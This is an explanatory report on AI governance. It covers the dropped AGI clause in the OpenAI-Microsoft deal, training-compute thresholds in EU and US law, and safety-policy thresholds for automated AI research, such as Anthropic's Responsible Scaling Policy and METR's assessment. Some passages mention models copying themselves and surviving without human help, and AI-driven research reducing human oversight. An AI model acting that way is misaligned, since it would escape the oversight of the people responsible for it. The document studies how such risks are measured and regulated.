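On 27 April 2026, two months after the joint statement, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the companies didn't disclose the cap.

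Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the published terms mostly support this. The summary doesn't mention AGI, and both the licence and the payments now have end dates. But the summary doesn't mention rights to the research methods, which under the October terms end at AGI or in 2030. If the companies kept that provision, the panel could still have a small role.

One explanation is that the definition failed. The parties reportedly added a profit test, then a panel, and finally removed AGI from the main terms without OpenAI ever having publicly declared it. Neither company's leader seemed to have much faith in the concept. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissing a self-declared AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it now expected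 the first AGI to be one step in a gradual progression of increasingly useful systems, a view that fits poorly with a contract that ends rights on a single day.

The other explanation is commercial. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI had signed a large cloud agreement with Amazon and hoped to list its shares within months, The New York Times (2026) reports. Microsoft was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was presenting its own frontier models by June.

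The commercial explanation accounts better for the timing, because the definition was just as vague in February, when both companies reaffirmed it, as it was in April. But its vagueness helps to explain why they removed AGI from the payment terms instead of only changing the rules on exclusivity. Investors in a company about to list its shares can estimate the cost of a capped payment that ends in 2030 more easily than the cost of one that ends when undisclosed experts apply a test that is also undisclosed.

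The clause had also lost much of its original purpose by then. In 2019 it kept AGI outside Microsoft's commercial licence, but the October 2025 agreement had already extended that licence to models built after AGI. The April terms are easy to apply and hard to game because they depend on a fixed date, the end of 2032. They also give Microsoft the same access whether OpenAI's models stop improving or surpass people at every kind of work.

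## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law

Legislators, unlike OpenAI, use training-compute thresholds to identify the most capable AI models early enough for someone to check them. A company can calculate the number of operations from its training plan, before there is a model to test.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for using training compute as the threshold. Models generally improve when developers train them with more computation, and researchers have fitted scaling laws, curves that predict how far a model's error falls as computation grows. The amount of computation is easy to calculate and requires no human baseline. The owner of a data centre can confirm it from chip usage without seeing the model. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also exempts small companies.

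### How to count the operations

For the kind of network behind most language models, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, and N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

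Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25, but well under half the 10^26 threshold in US laws. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, according to *scaling laws as governance clocks*. That comes to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

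Engineers can also estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice. At 40% of it, 10,000 A100s would need about thirteen weeks. An outsider who knows a company's chip count and running time can make a rough estimate the same way.

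Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, N in the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion for N gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the line.

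### The EU's presumption above 10^25

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with other models instead of with people, so its standard rises as the best models improve.

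The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This definition would be hard to apply alone, because somebody would have to test every model against the most advanced ones. Article 51(2) therefore adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

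A provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model no better than much smaller ones would have a reasonable case. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

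- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there can use it
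- the number of registered end users

DeepSeek-V3 competed with the leading models of its time on many benchmarks, but it was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for the presumption to apply. The Commission could still designate a model like it because of its benchmark results or number of users.

The Act also lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months.

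In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models, separate from its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They are not binding, but they clarify how to count training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers should estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run begins. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most companies use to adapt a model.

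Under a recital in the Act, the EU count should include all computation meant to improve the model before release. Besides pretraining, this covers fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and generating synthetic training data with another model.

### The 10^26 line in the United States

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first US training-compute threshold. Companies that developed models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government their plans, their security measures and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

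Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released the following month, as the first model in its data that was probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the order's main threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, no publicly released model exceeded that threshold during the fifteen months it was in force.

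California reused the figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many uses. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model.

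The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must also publish their safety frameworks. They must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding these duties by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. However, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could train the largest model in the world and still avoid them.

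The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from them (trained on their outputs) if this cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and a $500 million revenue test. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish annual reports. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

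| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force; the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

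California's legislators expected the definition to become outdated, but they made it harder to correct. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The final version replaced this power with an annual report to the legislature, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must write the first report by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), but any change to the definition still requires a new law.

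Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the department must consider how simple the test for coverage is, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute over tests of ability, because a company can't know in advance how well an unfinished model will score on a cybersecurity test, and outsiders would need access to the model to check the result.

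### Too many models above the line

The lawyers who first explained SB 53 to clients worried mainly that its scope would grow. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the annual review as a response to the likelihood that cheaper computing and continued investment would push more models over the compute threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Some might still fall outside the EU's rules, for example because nobody offers them there.

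Epoch AI reached similar conclusions by a related method. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then used the historical pattern of smaller runs to estimate how many models would be close to that size. Its central projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it as one model, so a regulator who counts every version separately would have more models to review.

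A regulator with enough staff to examine fifteen models a year might then have to examine a hundred, and could miss the one that matters most. As a remedy, Kumar and Manning tested a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. In their central forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run catches a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

### Capable models below the line

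Developers also learn to get more out of the same computation through better data, network designs and training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this progress by combining results from many benchmarks on one scale. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when legislators chose the threshold would take less computation than the EU's threshold after about fifteen months, and only 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, after two years. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years.

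A legislature must therefore lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, or raise it to keep covering only the largest models. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. The table shows how far the two thresholds diverge if both start at 10^26 operations.

| Years after the law | Line that catches the same abilities | Line that stays as close to the largest run |
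|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^27 |

After two years the lines differ by a factor of more than 700. Heim and Koessler recognised that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while growing evidence that the models just above it are harmless is a reason to raise it.

Whether the compute threshold should fall or rise depends on the danger. If legislators worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because an old level of ability remains dangerous until society has better defences. If they worry about unknown risks from models more capable than any before, only the newest models matter, and the threshold can rise. Legislators haven't chosen between these aims. California's law defines catastrophic risk by absolute amounts of harm, which suggests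 a falling threshold, but its revenue test and its use of the word "frontier" suggest a focus on the leading developers.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate how much computation the leading American AI companies used for training, because most kept the figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. These models included some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about using training loss to set limits.

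Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, discussed the consequences for regulation the same day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), he wrote that some of the models used far less than 10^26, and that much of their recent improvement came from better algorithms. He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This matters for SB 53, which counts later training as well as pretraining.

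The EU's rules probably change least. A Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate one below 10^25 if its abilities or reach justify it. The EU total also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which may put some models further above the threshold.

Under California's law, a developer can be covered while some of its models are not. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, and its revenue is far above $500 million. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold while several of its Opus models did not. The law's rules on transparency reports and safety-incident reports apply only to frontier models, so a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls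 outside both, even if it outperforms a competitor's model trained with 3 × 10^26. McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one that the threshold left unregulated.

New York will have the same gap from January because it uses the same threshold. If Biden's order were still in force, Anthropic wouldn't have had to report most of its 2026 models under the general threshold either. The practical effect is small in Anthropic's case, since it publishes safety reports on its models anyway. The greater danger is an equally efficient developer that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes nothing.

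The disclosure also weakens the forecasts of how many models would cross each threshold, because Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning had to estimate the figures that companies didn't publish. If those estimates are also too high, fewer models than forecast will exceed 10^26, and the law will cover too few models before it covers too many.

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. A federal bill uses the same figure, and *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes the bill as drafted by Anthropic. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. In *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes,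 2026), he warns that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their richer competitors.

Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan's figures showed that 10^27 is a poor guide to what a leading model needs. Most of this year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed line. McCandlish argued that the lower line might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains more efficiently, though he acknowledged he couldn't see the other developers' figures. Sacks's concern about small companies is still reasonable, because more start-ups will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP as chips become cheaper. A revenue test like California's would protect many of them without exempting efficient models from large companies.

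The consequences also extend to international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since a secret project would need too many of them to hide. backslashN points out that monitoring becomes harder if a frontier model needs less computation than the proposals assumed.

### How developers can stay below the line

A developer can fall below a compute threshold by accident, by training efficiently, or on purpose. The easiest way to do it on purpose is to stop just short, with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Scaling laws suggest that this weakens the model very little. With the exponent of 0.076 for parameters that OpenAI researchers found in 2020, a model with 10% fewer parameters has only about 0.8% more error in predicting text. The EU's margin for estimates adds some room, because a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith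 may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent, since a developer who uses less compute usually gets a less capable model. That would keep a company from halving its training compute to avoid a report, but it might well trim the last few percent.

Distillation allows larger reductions. Suppose a company uses a large model with 500 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text for a small model with 30 billion. Training the small model takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 10^25 FLOP. The small model exceeds the EU threshold only if the company counts the generation step, since training alone is far below it. Neither total includes the computation that trained the large model, though much of the small model's ability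 comes from it. New York's original bill addressed this by explicitly covering distilled models.

Other differences in how computation is counted can move a model across a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much computation, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024, but by July 2025 xAI was presenting Grok 4 as a model whose reinforcement learning used about as much computation as its pretraining. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, a company could halve its official total by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. California and the EU avoid this by counting both.

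Training-compute thresholds do not count inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Yet a user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, try several approaches or continue after a failure. In a March 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This required no special skill from the person running the model.

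The larger budget uses far less compute than a training run. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one five-millionth of 10^26. An attacker can therefore get more out of a model without approaching any legal threshold, and a regulator who tests the model with a small budget may underestimate what it can do. The institute's study also found improvement at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Better models and larger inference budgets both add to the danger, but training compute reflects only part of the improvement in models and does not include inference budgets.

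### Whether compute works as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker predicted much of this trouble in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the EU nor the Biden administration had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and no released model had yet reached the American threshold. Hooker also argued that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could know whether the numbers were right. Harms such as toxic text and leaks of private training data already occurred in much smaller models.

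Hooker's main evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, scored worse than Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. The difference in size overstates the difference in computation, because Meta trained its model on far more text. With 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon and 15 trillion for Llama, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so Falcon used about five times as much computation, rather than the twenty-two times that the parameter counts suggest. A threshold set between those two FLOP figures would still cover the weaker model and exempt the stronger one.

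Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. In their view, regulators should use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to determine which safeguards a developer needs. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, and they recommend updating the threshold and combining it with other measures. Tests of ability are better proxies, but they are expensive and come too late for regulators to use them to choose which developers must prepare for testing.

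This works well when the threshold catches too many models. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and the tests then show that the model needs no further safeguards. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they don't trigger the later tests. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, regulators have to adjust quickly. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and can designate individual models in the meantime. California has to wait for its annual report and then for the legislature to act.

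Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several risk measures. Kumar and Manning's calculations suggest that a moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it could still miss efficient ones. If the largest training run has used 10^27 FLOP, a rule that covers models within a factor of ten of it would start at 10^26 FLOP and exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. Hooker's index might catch them, but someone would have to test them first, and no rule would require that.

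Legislators could instead use compute or spending to choose companies, then apply the duties to all their capable models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 partly takes this approach. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. California could similarly require reports on every major model from a large frontier developer, which would cover the Claude models below 10^26 without a new compute threshold. This requirement would not cover a new company that trains one very efficient model.

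In November 2026, California's government published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also let the state order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. If the legislature adopts them, compute will matter less in deciding which companies have any duties. The state would then need standards for what a model can do, and its inspectors would have to decide which abilities to test and how large an inference budget to allow.

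## Company safety thresholds that name a junior researcher or a novice

AI companies began defining dangerous abilities in their safety policies in 2023, well before California considered similar standards. The policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company plans stronger safeguards or closer review. Many are human-referenced. Some depend on whether a model could replace the researchers who develop AI, because such a model might advance AI faster than anyone could check the results. Others depend on how much a model could help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon.

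Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a particularly clear example of how such wording ages, because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and a log of the changes.

### The entry-level researcher

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined its autonomy threshold mainly by tasks and did not mention a junior researcher. A model crossed the threshold if it succeeded at more than half of a class of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours and might be steps towards the model copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that called for more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stricter safeguards.

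Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP also added a threshold for AI research, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", judged by representative tasks, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress.

"Remote-only" makes the comparison easier to test, since it leaves out anything the researcher does in person. "Fully" makes the threshold much stricter, because a model that does 95% of the job and needs a person for the rest doesn't qualify, even if one junior researcher with the model can now do the work of twenty. The job also changes as models improve. An entry-level researcher in 2024 wrote most of their own code, while one in 2026 spends much of the day directing Claude. To replace the 2026 researcher, a model must also be good at supervising other copies of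 itself.

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, measured in effective compute, the amount of computation a developer would need to get the same result with the old methods. It estimated that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8-fold a year, and that improvements after training were equivalent to about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

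Achieving this doubling through research alone would require research to advance about 2.7 times as fast, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out. If training compute still grows 4.2-fold in the year, everything else must improve about 290-fold instead of 8.4-fold. The post also objects that developers can only infer effective compute from noisy benchmark results, and that progress will probably be even faster by the time a company has observed a year of 1,000-fold growth in effective compute.

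### Asking the staff

By early 2026 Anthropic's automated tests of research skill were close to saturation, so the company relied more on its employees' judgement. In November 2025 it surveyed 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, mostly people who were among the heaviest users of its programming agent. None thought the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. They reported a median productivity gain of 100% and a mean of 220%.

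The following February, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so, and the company concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

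The answers had begun to change by April. In a survey on Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought Anthropic already had such a replacement. Four more gave the model an even chance of becoming one after three months' work on its surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened before. That may be right, since people can easily misread a question about a "drop-in replacement". But if a company discusses the question only with those who answered yes, the count can fall but not rise.

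With a sample this small, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of the employees' colleagues holding the opposite view, even if the 16 had been chosen at random. Heavy users may also be more enthusiastic than most, and all the respondents work for the company whose model they are judging.

METR (2026) criticised this evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's current models. METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before a model could do the whole job. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence that appeared after the report, and considered the report's own evidence inadequate. Outsiders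 were in a worse position than METR to judge that evidence because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied on internal tests and a survey that Anthropic had only summarised.

METR had good reason to distrust self-reports. In a trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys.

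The way a company words the question matters too. In a survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The two figures can differ because AI lets people do quick, low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's larger March poll of 130 research staff produced a median estimate of about four times the output with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict interpretation of that estimate, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered an effect that large very unlikely.

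Records of work avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that each researcher's effective output therefore more than doubled, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. An agent that writes long-winded code would raise the count without adding to the research.

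### From one junior to the whole department

Anthropic removed the reference to a junior researcher from its policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This kept the old speed test, but readers noticed that it could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity.

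The two readings differ greatly because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a laboratory that doubles its staff but keeps the same chips doesn't progress twice as fast. On the productivity reading, the median answer in the Opus 4.5 survey would already have put that model at the threshold, and the estimates for Mythos Preview would have put it well beyond.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, ruled out the productivity reading. Under this version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. For example, if effective compute would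 normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

The test had therefore changed from replacing one junior employee to replacing the entire research department. A model that could do every entry-level job but couldn't choose a research direction would have met the 2024 threshold, but under the new wording it would also have to double the pace of progress.

In July, Anthropic revised the speed test again to also compare progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose that progress has run at 1.0 units a year and would have slowed to 0.6 this year because the easy discoveries are used up, but with AI doing much of the research it reaches 1.2. That is twice the expected rate, so it could cross the threshold under the April wording. It doesn't meet the July threshold because it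 is only 1.2 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. This aim is reasonable, but the new test can miss an important loss of oversight. In the example, AI already accounts for half of all progress, and a company that depends this heavily on models has less human oversight of its research than before, however fast the research goes. Anthropic conceded in the same document that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

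### Baselines with a date

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also compare models with researchers, but they use different people and baselines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for self-improvement, "High" and the more serious "Critical". A model reaches High if its effect, relative to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to its own research teams and to historical rates of progress.

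| Policy | Test of replacement or assistance | Test of speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Replaces an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of progress in one | The average of 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice as fast | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help |
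| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Critical: five times as fast | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Replaces any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster | Historical rates |

A dated baseline shows gains that build up gradually across releases. Suppose each new model lets researchers do 30% more than they could with the previous one. A company that compares each model only with the last release will find a modest improvement every time and never a doubling. But by the third model, output is about 2.2 times its 2024 level (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). The fixed date also keeps the human side of the comparison from changing when people adopt new tools, as the translators did in the invented registration scheme.

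However, a company can no longer observe how its researchers worked in 2024. To recreate those conditions, it would have to take away tools they now depend on, and some of those researchers have left or forgotten how they used to work. METR ran into this problem in early 2026 when it tried to repeat its trial with programmers. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the trial was left with the people and tasks for which AI made the least difference.

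A date also doesn't separate AI's contribution from everything else that has changed since. A laboratory with three times as many chips and twice as many staff as in 2024 should progress faster even without help from its models. These changes accumulate each year, so the comparison increasingly depends on a statistical model of what would have happened without AI's help. The date also doesn't define a "very good mid-career engineer", whose value to a researcher depends on the project and on how well the two work together.

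### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to apply such a comparison was METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let its staff use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

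For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single score fitted from many benchmarks. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

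The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not extend to messier work. This limitation matters because Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in aggregate capabilities.

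The threshold also requires that the acceleration come largely from automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help other companies speed up their own work. That is plausible, since competitors would benefit from knowing how a laboratory doubled its pace. But the same reason applies to almost any strong evidence about this threshold, so the public may never see the best evidence of whether a company has crossed it.

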